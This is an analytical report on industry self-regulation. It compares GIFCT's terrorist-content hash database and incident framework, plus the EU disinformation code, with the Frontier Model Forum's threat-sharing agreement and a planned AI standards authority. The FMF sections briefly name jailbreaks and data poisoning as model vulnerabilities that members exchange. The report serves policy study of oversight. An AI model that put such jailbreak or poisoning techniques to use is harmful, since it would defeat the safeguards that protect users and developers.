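# Content self-regulation by technology platforms as a precedent for AI industry bodies

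## What industry self-regulation is and why firms attempt it

Industry self-regulation means that competing firms set rules or run shared services for themselves without being legally required to. Chemical manufacturers and nuclear power operators did this before social media existed. From about 2016, the largest social media and video companies tried it for terrorist propaganda and then for disinformation. One of them, Facebook (now Meta), also created an outside panel to review its decisions about what users may post. The companies that build the most capable AI models began founding their own bodies in 2023, and three of them were planning another in September 2026.

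Microsoft, and Google through its subsidiary YouTube, helped found the main shared body in each field, so the platforms' record is an obvious place to look for hints about how the AI bodies will fare. In *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, Appel (2024) argues that the debate over regulating social media can inform the one over generative AI, but grants that the analogy is incomplete. Appel's argument also rests on content moderation, which is not the main business of the AI bodies.

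### Self-regulation, co-regulation and state regulation

The three arrangements differ in who writes the rules and who can punish a breach. Under state regulation, a legislature or public agency does both. Under self-regulation, the firms do both, though they may not punish breaches at all. Under co-regulation, the firms write or sign the detailed commitments, and a public authority supervises or enforces them.

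Much of this vocabulary comes from the European Union. Under its *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2003), co-regulation had to start from a statute in which lawmakers set the objectives and entrusted recognised parties, such as firms or associations, with reaching them. *Directive (EU) 2018/1808* (2018), a law on television and video services, requires only a "legal link" between self-regulation and the national legislator, with room for the state to step in if the scheme misses its objectives. The 2003 agreement also ruled out self-regulation and co-regulation "where fundamental rights or important political options are at stake". A voluntary code on disinformation would have been difficult to justify by that standard, because it can hardly avoid affecting freedom of expression.

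European policy on disinformation has used all three arrangements. The code of practice that platforms signed in 2018 was self-regulation, because no statute backed it. It became co-regulation in 2025, when it joined the framework of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that sets duties for online platforms. Firms still choose whether to sign the code, but a public authority now supervises their commitments. The DSA's own duties are state regulation. The heaviest, including risk assessments and audits, apply to very large online platforms, which are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

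The AI example is still a plan. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea and modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees US brokers. The working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. "Frontier" is the industry's word for general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. The body would support outside tests of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of American reporting.

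FINRA is a slightly misleading model for this. Minow and Minow's *Social Media Companies Should Pursue Serious Self-Supervision — Soon* presents it as self-regulation, but also explains that a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, can review FINRA's disciplinary proceedings and propose changes to its rules. Under the definitions above, that is co-regulation. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, according to Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. They now intend to go ahead "without government oversight" and hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Their plan is self-regulation because it follows FINRA's outline but has no public supervisor.

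### The four main bodies

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) on 26 June 2017. It set out to stop terrorist and violent extremist content from spreading online. *Fighting Terror with Tech* (Fink and Saltman, 2025), written by senior GIFCT staff, reports that the forum has more than 35 member technology companies and became an independent non-profit in 2020.

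The Oversight Board reviews content decisions for one firm, Meta. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a blueprint for the Board in 2018, and it heard its first cases in October 2020 (Meta, *Creating the Oversight Board*). Meta funds the Board through a trust, into which it put $130 million to cover six years (Lawfare, *General Documents*). The Board has recently sought influence over other companies, including AI developers (Bell, 2026, *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*).

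The EU Code of Practice on Disinformation dates from 2018, when Facebook, Google and Twitter were among its first signatories. It covers many firms, and each company or organisation that signs chooses which commitments to accept. The code was strengthened in 2022, and in 2025 it joined the Digital Services Act (DSA) framework and was renamed a Code of Conduct.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023 to work on severe risks from frontier models. Like GIFCT, it serves several competitors at once. Its founders promised an advisory board, a charter and an executive board, and the FMF described itself at launch as "one vehicle for cross-organizational discussions and actions on AI safety".

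Strictly speaking, the Oversight Board is not industry self-regulation, because none of Meta's competitors take part. It belongs in the comparison because it is the most developed case of a technology company submitting its decisions to outsiders. Since Meta is the only company involved, the board does not face the risk that some members will leave the work to others, but it does depend on Meta's cooperation.

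### Why firms volunteer

One motive is to protect a shared reputation. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of a chemical industry programme, observe that outsiders often treat all members of an industry as "tarred by the same brush", so a few poor performers can lead to regulation for everyone. AI developers face the same risk. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, Coxon warned that "AI companies", in the plural, were gambling with people's lives. A firm that believes it is more careful than its rivals gets little credit if the public cannot tell the difference, so it has a reason to improve its rivals' conduct too.

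However, a scheme could improve its members' reputations enough to be worth joining without making anyone else much safer. Barnett and King found signs that a self-regulatory institution reduced the harm that spread from its participants to the wider industry, but King and Lenox concluded from the chemical programme that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

Other problems are technical, and no firm can solve them alone. Fink and Saltman describe how a recruiter for the terrorist group ISIS might approach someone on a large open platform, then quickly move the conversation to a smaller, less regulated one. Neither company sees the whole sequence. In December 2016, six months before GIFCT formally existed, its four founders launched the infrastructure for a shared database of hashes. These are short digital fingerprints that let a company recognise a copy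 of a known image or video without receiving the file. Such a database is useful to each firm whatever the public thinks of the industry.

Firms also regulate themselves to head off law. Regulatory threat, the chance as firms see it that government will impose binding rules if voluntary measures fail, gives them a reason to act early and on terms they draft themselves. Minow and Minow make a reasonable case for letting them, arguing that companies have knowledge, resources and flexibility that a legislature lacks, and that the US Congress was unlikely to regulate social media soon. But if Congress is unlikely to act, firms have less to head off, and they lose one of their main reasons to take a voluntary scheme seriously.

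Rivals suspect that firms also use self-regulation to limit competition. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. He did not dispute the need for guardrails but objected to who would write them. Gomez has an obvious interest because he competes with these companies, but Minow and Minow, who favour self-regulation, also accept that it tends to benefit incumbents over new entrants.

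### Free-riding, in numbers

A firm can want all of these things and still prefer that somebody else pay for them. A firm free-rides when it benefits from other firms' safety spending or good reputation without bearing the cost.

Take five identical firms. Each can spend 10 on safety, and each firm's spending yields a benefit of 4 to every one of the five, itself included. One firm's choice then looks like this:

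| Other firms that spend | Its net gain if it spends | Its net gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 |

If all five firms spend, each pays 10, receives 5 × 4 = 20 and gains 10. Yet each firm does better by 6 if it keeps its money, however many of the others spend, because its own spending costs it 10 and returns only 4. All five can work this out, so none spends and each gains nothing. The group forgoes 20 in benefits for every 10 it would have spent.

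Suppose a firm that does not spend faces a penalty *L* with probability *p*. Its expected penalty is *pL*, and spending is worthwhile only when *pL* exceeds 6. The penalty must therefore exceed 12 if the group catches half of the firms that do not spend, and 60 if it catches one in ten.

In this sum, monitoring raises *p* and sanctions raise *L*. An annual self-report raises *p* very little, but an inspection by someone the company does not control can raise it a good deal. Sanctions include expulsion, bad publicity and loss of access to a shared service. Their severity is limited because a member of a voluntary body can always leave. If membership is worth 8 to a firm, it will leave rather than accept a penalty above 8, so the body has to detect shirking more than three times in four to deter it. Competition law lowers the limit further, as King and Lenox note, because it often restricts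 the penalties that competitors may agree to impose on one another.

An outside threat works in two ways. Where a public authority can punish an individual firm, the threat adds directly to *L*, and the firm cannot escape it by leaving the club. Where the threat is a new law that would burden the whole industry, it gives each firm less incentive to act than it seems to. Suppose the law would cost each firm 100. A firm will spend on safety to avoid the law only if not spending would raise the chance of the law by more than six percentage points. A firm that thinks its own behaviour will hardly affect whether the law passes can also free-ride on the effort to avoid legislation.

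Shared services can make a safety measure worthwhile to a firm without any penalty, by lowering its cost. If a common tool cuts the cost from 10 to 3, the firm's own return of 4 covers it, and the firm will act even if nobody monitors it. By this reasoning, bodies that pool information should hold together more easily than bodies that ask for costly restraint.

The example is simpler than any real industry. Its firms choose once, whereas real firms deal with each other year after year and can stop cooperating with one that lets them down. They can also shame a laggard in front of its peers, and over time a code may change what managers think is normal. King and Lenox give shaming and changing norms as the main reasons to think self-regulation might work without formal sanctions. Real firms are also unequal. King and Lenox draw on the economist Mancur Olson to argue that in a small group,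 one member may value the common good enough to contribute more than its share. In the example, a firm large enough to get back 11 from its own spending would spend whatever the other four did. This is one reason to expect the biggest companies to found these bodies, and it may apply to frontier AI because the field has few companies.

### Who joins, and for what

Membership also creates a problem of adverse selection, in which weak performers join for the badge. Suppose dues are 2 and outsiders cannot see how members behave. A firm with a good record stays out because people already trust it and the badge is worth only 1 to it, while a firm with a poor record gains 5 and joins. King and Lenox call the result a "smoke screen." The common standard makes members look alike, and a poor performer can cite its membership after an accident as evidence of good faith. A related problem, moral hazard,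 arises after a firm joins, when it adopts the outward form of the standard but skips the effort.

Entry requirements help with adverse selection. GIFCT, for instance, checks a company's transparency, human rights and policy arrangements before admitting it. But only continued checking helps with moral hazard. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* similarly lists the common features of successful programmes: pressure from government or campaign groups, impartial evaluation, often by third parties, and a forum for making new rules. In the 2018 directive, EU lawmakers likewise called a "legislative backstop" an important factor in getting firms to comply with codes, and asked for specific targets, independent monitoring and effective enforcement.

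Four tests follow for judging any of these bodies, whether its subject is terrorist videos or AI models.

1. Did the body change conduct? The comparison is with what the firms would have done anyway, so a long list of members or signatures is not enough.
2. Could outsiders check? This is the test of *p*, and it fails if the only evidence of compliance comes from the companies themselves.
3. Did it bind the unwilling? The informative cases are those in which a firm wanted to refuse, and either complied at some cost to itself or walked away.
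4. Did it survive a change in politics? A scheme that firms joined under regulatory threat may weaken when a new government withdraws the threat, or when officials begin to treat the safety work itself as objectionable.

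## How the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism shares information

Members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) share a database of hashes (digital fingerprints) of terrorist content and an alert system for the hours after an attack. Neither requires members to remove anything. This is close to the low-burden cooperation that the five-firm example supports.

### One video's path through the database

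When moderators or software at a GIFCT member's video-hosting site find a terrorist group's propaganda video, the site computes a hash of the file, which is a string of digits. If the video meets the criteria in GIFCT's taxonomy for what may enter the database, the site uploads the hash with labels that describe the content. It shares nothing about the user who posted the video. The site has to apply the taxonomy itself because nobody can tell from the hash what the video shows.

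A week later, somebody uploads a copy to a file-storage service that is also a member. The service hashes the new file and automatically compares the hash with the database. If it finds a match, it sends the file to a human reviewer, who confirms that the two are the same and decides what to do under the service's own terms. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* describes these steps and stresses that adding a hash "does not prompt any direct or automatic action" on another member's platform. The service may delete the copy, or keep it because the uploader is a journalist or researcher.

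Members usually have a person review matches, but this is not a condition of membership. GIFCT does not dictate how members use the hashes or enforce their own rules, so a member could in principle delete every match without human review.

Many members do not use the database. GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, and it lists 23 companies and services that had connected to the database or were doing so, counting Meta, Facebook and Instagram separately. The list includes YouTube, Microsoft, LinkedIn, Discord, Twitch, Dropbox, Pinterest and Zoom, along with small services such as JustPaste.it, where people post text and images. It includes none of the seven companies that joined GIFCT in 2025, among them TikTok and Snap. X, formerly Twitter, left GIFCT the same year. When a video moves from YouTube to a platform that isn't connected, that platform relies on whatever defences it has built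 itself.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, finds exact copies. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. The method therefore almost never flags the wrong file, but anyone can defeat it by re-saving a video at lower quality.

Perceptual hashing can match files that differ slightly. PDQ, a method for images, records the broad pattern of light and dark in a picture as a hash of 256 ones and zeros. Similar pictures produce hashes that are "mathematically close to each other", according to GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*. To compare two pictures, a platform counts the positions at which their hashes differ. Unrelated pictures differ at about 128 of the 256 positions on average.

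The platform then has to decide how many differences to allow. If it allows 30, it will still recognise a known image after compression changes 12 digits. But mirroring the image, adding a thick border and laying text across it might change 90 digits, so the copy would get through. Raising the limit to 100 would catch that copy, but would also flag innocent pictures with a similar layout. Uploaders have even more ways to avoid a match with video, because a method that summarises a whole recording may miss a thirty-second clip from the middle of it.

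Perceptual hashing also does not account for meaning. As Ofcom, the British communications regulator, explains in *Perceptual hashing technology*, it measures how similar two images are, not whether they depict the same thing. Footage of the same killing from another angle needs a new hash. A news programme that shows a frame of a propaganda video to condemn it may match the original.

When members find altered versions of an item, they add hashes of those versions to the database. At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes for 408,000 distinct items, or roughly six per item. Altered versions probably explain much of the difference, though some of the extra hashes may come from hashing the same file by several methods.

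### From a UN list to behaviour labels

At first, the database covered only images and videos from groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list for al-Qaida and ISIL. Companies could use the list to avoid arguing over who was a terrorist, because governments had already decided, but it left out almost all far-right violence. In March 2019, a white supremacist who belonged to no listed group livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. GIFCT then expanded the database's scope to include footage that attackers make of their own violence.

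GIFCT expanded the database again after GIFCT (2021), a report on the taxonomy that drew on outside experts and member companies. The expansion opened the database to attackers' manifestos, branded propaganda in formats such as PDF, and web addresses that lead to such material. GIFCT says one aim was to address the wider counterterrorism field's bias towards Islamist extremism.

Today no single government list decides what goes in. A hash can carry a label for a UN-listed group, a label for a type of behaviour, or a label for a particular attack, and it may have more than one. At the end of 2025, about 92% of hashes had a behaviour label. Among those hashes, GIFCT reports the following split:

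| Behaviour label | Share of behaviour-labelled hashes |
|---|---|
| Glorification of terrorist acts | 75.62% |
| Graphic violence tied to an attack or similar event | 16.02% |
| Recruitment and instruction | 6.29% |
| Imminent credible threats | 2.07% |

The largest category, content that glorifies attacks, also leaves the most room for disagreement. A reviewer can usually recognise bomb-making instructions, but whether a video glorifies an attack often depends on who posted it and why, which a hash does not record.

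The database covers about 329,000 distinct images, 79,000 videos and 200 text items. Members added about 123,500 hashes in 2025, growth of roughly 5%. GIFCT opened the text category after a 2021 report, and the small number of text items suggests that expanding the taxonomy does not by itself get members to contribute.

Members can say whether they agree with the labels on one another's hashes and with the decision to include each item. At the end of 2025, only about 2% of hashes had any such feedback. GIFCT says that the vast majority of it was favourable, which is some evidence that those hashes are sound. The rest may be just as good, but there is no feedback from other members to confirm it.

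### Who can declare an incident

The alert system, which GIFCT calls the Incident Response Framework, dates from the Christchurch attack. GIFCT revised it in September 2025, and it now has three types of activation:

- A **Perpetrator Content Incident** applies when an attacker or accomplice has produced footage or other media of the attack. Members may then add hashes of it to the database under a label for that attack.
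- A **Digital Footprint Incident** applies when the attacker had a significant online presence but made no media during the attack. Members share information about that presence.
- An **Incident Advisory** covers events that are still very unclear or have no obvious end.

GIFCT does not activate the framework for most of the violence that members discuss. In 2025 members alerted one another to 113 incidents, and GIFCT activated the framework 14 times, bringing the total since 2019 to 35. GIFCT's Operating Board, which consists of member companies, formally decides whether to declare a Perpetrator Content Incident, with the executive director involved "as needed". GIFCT tells the affected government and its own outside advisers that it has activated the framework, but neither has a vote.

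GIFCT's *Perpetrator Content Incident Activated in Response to Violent Extremist Event in Kuching* (2026) describes the response to a recent attack in Malaysia. Members were already exchanging information about the violence when GIFCT declared the incident at 8:46 a.m. US Eastern time on 21 October. GIFCT alerted all its members, the Malaysian government and its advisory committee, and kept passing on public information about the attacker. Members uploaded hashes and searched their own platforms. GIFCT closed the incident about 31 hours later, based on the time since the attack and members' reports of attempts to upload new versions. By then members had added about 826 visually distinct items.

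A month earlier, GIFCT had followed the same procedure after an attack in the Philippines. It kept that incident open for almost three days, and members added about three items, according to GIFCT's *Perpetrator Content Incident Activated in Response to Violent Extremist Event in Banga* (2026). The count doesn't show whether hardly anyone tried to spread the footage or members missed most of it.

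Activations have risen steeply. GIFCT's running list, *Incident Response Activity*, has 21 for 2026 up to 2 October, including seven Perpetrator Content Incidents. GIFCT announced three more of that type later in October, for attacks in South Africa, Romania and Malaysia. That makes at least 24 activations in 2026, compared with 14 in all of 2025, and at least 59 since 2019. The rise is steeper for attacks with footage. GIFCT opened hash sharing for 13 attacks from 2019 to 2025, and for ten between March and October 2026. Some of the rise may come from the 2025 revision, which widened the framework's scope, so the numbers do not measure how much more often attackers now film themselves.

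### Christchurch and Buffalo

The best-known test of the framework came on 14 May 2022, when a gunman murdered ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and livestreamed the attack on Twitch. The Christchurch gunman had livestreamed his attack on Facebook in 2019. The hash database existed during both attacks, but GIFCT had no incident procedure in 2019 and had to improvise a separate label for the Christchurch footage.

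Facebook said that it received the first user report about the Christchurch video 29 minutes after the stream began, when the broadcast was already over. Twitch stopped the Buffalo stream within two minutes (Kramer, 2022, *The terrorism database big platforms rely on*). Twitch deserves most of the credit for this large improvement, because a hash database cannot recognise a live broadcast that nobody has seen before, and GIFCT can only declare an incident once its members know about it.

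GIFCT's own contribution has to be judged by what happened to copies of the attack videos. Facebook said it removed about 1.5 million copies of the Christchurch video in the first 24 hours and blocked 1.2 million of them at upload. Hash matching can therefore stop copies on a large scale, but about 300,000 still got past it on a single platform. Copies of the Buffalo video also got through. According to press reports at the time, one copy on the video host Streamable was viewed more than three million times, and users shared links to it on the large social networks. Matching uploaded files against a database doesn't catch links to files hosted elsewhere. GIFCT had already added web addresses to its taxonomy by the time of the Buffalo attack, but its plans for 2026 still included exploring how members should share them.

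It would be tempting to compare the two attacks by the number of hashes in the database, but the figures in GIFCT's annual report show why that does not work:

| Attack | Hashes at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Udaipur, India, June 2022 | 119,764 |
| Christchurch, New Zealand, March 2019 | 90,772 |
| Buffalo, United States, May 2022 | 46,280 |
| Halle, Germany, October 2019 | 32,258 |
| Odintsovo, Russia, December 2025 | 6,652 |
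| Eight other attacks together | 7,393 |

GIFCT's database holds about half as many hashes for the Buffalo attack as for Christchurch. Fewer altered versions may have circulated, or members may have needed fewer hashes because their perceptual hashing had improved by 2022, or they may have searched less thoroughly. The database holds more hashes for Udaipur, where two attackers filmed the murder of one man, than for either of the other attacks. A large count is evidence of effort and of many variants, but it is a poor measure of how many people saw the footage.

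### Activity and effect

Nearly everything GIFCT publishes about its performance is a count of hashes, activations, members or events. To judge GIFCT's effect, an outsider would want to know how many copies a platform found only because another company had hashed them first, how long those copies stayed up, and how many matches were mistakes.

The limited evidence on GIFCT's effectiveness comes from particular cases and informed opinion. Seven months after the Christchurch attack, a gunman livestreamed an assault on a synagogue in Halle. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) reports that GIFCT's increased capacity was credited with keeping the video from going viral. It also quotes Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, who told the US Congress that GIFCT had been "somewhat successful in building capabilities in smaller members". Both judgements are plausible. A small service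 with few moderators has the most to gain from other companies' work. But Halle was one attack, and nobody knows how far the video would have spread without GIFCT.

Members kept contributing to the database in 2025 although they didn't have to, which is weak evidence that at least some of them find it useful.

GIFCT can document some changes in conduct more directly. While working towards the forum's membership criteria in 2025, six platforms made a public commitment to human rights and three published their first transparency reports. The requirement to meet the criteria probably helped bring about these changes, but they concern companies' commitments and reporting, not how much terrorist content remains on their services.

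The hash database is also of little use against the recruiter in Fink and Saltman's example, because a conversation that moves between platforms may involve no known file to match. A group of investigators from member companies reached a similar conclusion in 2025 and developed a new non-disclosure agreement under which members could exchange other kinds of signals. GIFCT expected members to adopt it in 2026 and promised safeguards. These will be necessary because information about how users behave is much harder to separate from their identities than a hash is.

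### The "content cartel" objection

Douek, a legal scholar, gives the most developed criticism of the whole arrangement. Douek defines a "content cartel" as an arrangement between platforms to remove content or actors from their services together "without adequate oversight". Douek does not oppose all cooperation, and accepts that competition cannot solve some problems of online speech and that people removed from one platform often carry on at another. But Douek objects that cooperation of this kind "lessens public pressure without increasing public accountability".

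Outsiders cannot see what the companies have agreed to treat as terrorist content. Only GIFCT and the member companies that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database. Even a researcher with a full copy would learn little from it, because hashes protect users' privacy by being impossible to turn back into pictures. In response, GIFCT publishes its taxonomy and an annual breakdown of the database. It also worked with START, an American research consortium on terrorism, on recommendations for improving transparency and accuracy, and said in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* that it would implement them throughout 2025. The figures for that year are fairly detailed, but they describe labels that members chose. They include no error rate, and outsiders cannot check whether the material labeled "glorification" deserves that label.

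A mistake in a shared database matters more than one made by a single company, because every company that uses the database can repeat it. Douek gives an example from the older databases that platforms use to block child sexual abuse material. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, added the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions to its list. British internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia entry, and most people in the UK temporarily could not edit Wikipedia at all. The definition of terrorist content is far more contested than that of child sexual abuse material, on which almost everybody agrees, so one should expect more errors of judgement.

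GIFCT responds that a hash triggers no automatic removal and that members can dispute or withdraw it. The first safeguard depends on the quality of each company's review, and a small company with few moderators may simply trust a label from YouTube or Meta. Members have made little use of the second, with a feedback rate of 2%. Companies also delete the original files when their retention periods expire, but they do not have to withdraw the hashes. If a hash remains after the file is deleted, even the company that added it can no longer check whether it was right.

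Douek also expects definitions to widen. When companies first discussed a terrorism database in 2016, executives hesitated because some governments use the word "terrorist" to silence opponents. One predicted that governments "would all come knocking". The companies changed their minds by the end of that year, and in 2019 a Facebook representative told US senators that GIFCT had expanded its mandate. According to Douek, politicians and researchers have proposed similar arrangements for foreign influence campaigns, deepfakes and hate speech, each time citing the previous scheme as a model.

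GIFCT's taxonomy has widened since Douek wrote, but with decent justification. A database that excluded the Christchurch video would have been hard to defend, and one that covered only Islamist groups would have been biased. GIFCT says its criteria rest on broad agreement among members and on outside advice. It has also kept to terrorism and violent extremism. So far the database only partly supports Douek's prediction, which was about the whole field and not just GIFCT.

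Douek points out that the companies could have competed to build the best systems for removing terrorist content but instead agreed to cooperate on more uniform norms. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, describes this as a choice between centralised and distributed moderation. If ten platforms judge a disputed video separately, some will probably leave it up and the public can compare their reasons, whereas one company's opinion may settle the matter if all ten begin from the same label.

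GIFCT has a good formal reply to Douek, because every member applies its own terms, but outsiders cannot tell how independently members decide in practice. Figures on how often members review a match and decide to keep the content would do much to answer Douek's criticism. If the rate were close to zero, either the labels would be excellent or the members would not really be judging for themselves, and outsiders would need a sample of the disputed items to tell which.

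### The human rights assessment and the advisory bodies

In its first year as an independent organisation, GIFCT asked BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a consultancy, to carry out a human rights impact assessment, which GIFCT published in 2021. GIFCT later adopted a human rights policy, and it requires each member to commit publicly to the UN's principles on business and human rights. GIFCT and BSR also trained members' staff to apply those principles to content moderation.

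GIFCT (2025) says that one of the assessment's key recommendations was to expand the Operating Board beyond the four founders. The board changed its rules in 2024, and at the end of 2025 members elected Discord and Twitch to serve the following year. This fairly simple reform took more than four years, and it added companies to the board rather than outsiders. In its report for 2025, GIFCT still described implementing the assessment's recommendations as important. BSR had since worked with GIFCT on reviews of applicants and members, which gave it detailed knowledge of the organisation but made it less suitable as an independent judge of progress.

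For most of GIFCT's time as an independent organization, its main source of outside input was its Independent Advisory Committee. GIFCT (2020) announced the first members in June of that year. The committee's job was to advise the Operating Board and produce an annual report on GIFCT's priorities and past performance. According to GIFCT's call for applicants, *Membership, Independent Advisory Committee* (2025), most members came from civil society and a minority from governments and international bodies. By the end of 2025 the committee had 18 members. The governments of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand had seats, as did the European Union and the UN's counter-terrorism directorate.

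The committee could only advise, and it seems to have wanted more contact with the people who made decisions. Its chair, Jonathan Russell, wrote in GIFCT's 2025 report that members unanimously called for "more dynamic and collaborative exchanges" with GIFCT and the board. He also warned against narrowing GIFCT's remit while governments were dismantling some of their own counter-terrorism institutions.

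Within a year GIFCT replaced the committee. On 2 October 2026 GIFCT and its Operating Board announced that they would change how they engage with outsiders, and on 18 November they presented a new Independent Advisory Council. GIFCT (2026) describes the new model as more "flexible, integrated, and expertise-driven". Closer integration could give advisers the access that Russell asked for, but it could also make them less willing to criticise GIFCT. The benefit of flexibility is doubtful too, because the old committee had a fixed duty to evaluate GIFCT every year.

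GIFCT and the companies that run it redesigned the body that reviews GIFCT's performance. The old committee had only modest powers. Its advisers could not examine the hashes because GIFCT restricts the database to itself and to companies that have signed the sharing agreement. The new council cannot examine them either, under the same rule.

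## How AI developers share threat information through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) gives competing AI developers a private channel for warning one another, as GIFCT does for platforms. Its six members use it to exchange reports of weaknesses and dangers in AI models. These reports are harder to check than a video fingerprint, and a company has more to lose by sharing them.

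### A trade association run by its members

Under US tax law, the FMF is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, its members fund it through fees, and their representatives make up the operating board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. Unusually for a trade association, it has a policy against lobbying. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policies. He then asked for clear guidance on which security information firms may share under antitrust and export control law, which is fairly close to policy advocacy.

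Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each have one seat on the board of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Most of the board members listed in its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) work on policy or public affairs, such as Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. They are well placed to decide what their companies may disclose, but the technical work requires specialists. The FMF can't employ many specialists on revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, so it relies heavily on those at its member companies.

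Those specialists work in groups on biological risks, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems and "frontier AI frameworks". These frameworks are documents that set out which capabilities a developer would treat as dangerous and how it would respond. By June 2026 the FMF had added a group on nuclear risks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to September 2026. The technical reports explain how to put a framework into practice: testing for dangerous capabilities, setting thresholds, choosing safeguards, deciding when to bring in outside assessors and handling cyber risks. A company writing its first framework would find them useful, but members don't have to follow them.

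One brief, from March 2025, proposes three tiers for the results of biological safety tests: some for the public, some for trusted experts only, and some for nobody outside the company. The FMF said this reflected preliminary thinking across its member firms, so the companies were working out among themselves how much the public should learn about their tests.

### The AI Safety Fund

The FMF also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that its four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. Grants across the two rounds averaged about $400,000. The fund had not awarded a third round by August 2026. The FMF plans to spend the rest of the money on "narrowly-scoped" projects, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety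 Fund*.

One grant helped SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, build a test of 322 questions that measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Another went to Nemesys Insights for about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. At the end of 2025 Nemesys had not yet released the prompts, pending a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous. Developers, regulators and academics can all use the virology test, so the fund has produced at least one thing that is useful beyond the membership.

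The AI Safety Fund has lost some of its independence. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran it until Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) then took over, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund exists partly to pay for independent tests of frontier models, and the developers' own association now manages the money. SecureBio published its test while Meridian ran the fund, so the quality of that test doesn't indicate how the FMF will choose grantees.

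### The March 2025 agreement

At first the FMF passed on warnings informally. It alerted researchers at other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards) and when OpenAI reported on people misusing its models. Both companies were making this material public anyway. After about a year of work with its members' experts and lawyers, the FMF announced on 28 March 2025 that every member had signed an agreement to create a channel for confidential material.

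The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks and "data poisoning", in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from. Threats are attempts to access models without authorisation or manipulate them, and a warning might describe who is behind an attempt or how it works. Capabilities of concern are model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously in dangerous ways.

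Only members may send or receive this information, and no member has to send anything. The founders' original mandate also included governments and other interested parties. In February 2026 the FMF said it intended to try sharing with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still working on this.

The FMF also restricts how recipients may use shared information. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety and security, including improving safeguards, testing models and repairing a company's own systems. A firm that learns of a flaw in a rival's model may check its own model for the same flaw but may not use the information to win the rival's customers.

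Telling a government is not among the nine. Unless the full agreement makes an exception, a member that learned something alarming about a rival through the channel would need another basis for warning officials. This secrecy probably makes companies more willing to share, but it also means six companies could know of a serious danger that no public authority knows about.

The Frontier Model Forum published the first account of results in its February 2026 *Progress Update*. It reported that members had exchanged material ranging from "security vulnerabilities and jailbreak repositories to enhanced safety protocols". They had also used the channel to write guidance on dual-use prompts (questions whose answers could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker) and to build datasets for testing how models respond to them. In May the Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety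 and security improvements across member firms".

These claims may well be true, but the FMF did not give the number of reports or any example of a flaw that one member fixed because another had warned it. Its examples are also mostly about flaws and defences, and none involves a developer discovering a dangerous capability in its own model and telling its competitors. That would be the hardest kind of sharing for a company to agree to, and it may be happening in secret or hardly at all.

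### Sharing, reporting and response

The FMF's May 2026 brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. One is information sharing, which is usually voluntary, continues over time and runs in all directions. For example, a developer might find that a certain kind of request gets its model to help break into computer networks, and warn its competitors, whose models may have the same weakness.

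If an attacker uses the weakness against a hospital, the developer may be legally required to notify a public authority within a fixed period, which is called incident reporting. Meanwhile, the developer's staff close the attacker's account, repair the safeguard and find out what went wrong, which is called incident response.

The FMF does only the first of these. In its slides for a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, it said that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". It also recommends designing information-sharing schemes so they do not accidentally trigger reporting duties, because companies would share less if any warning to their peers might involve a regulator.

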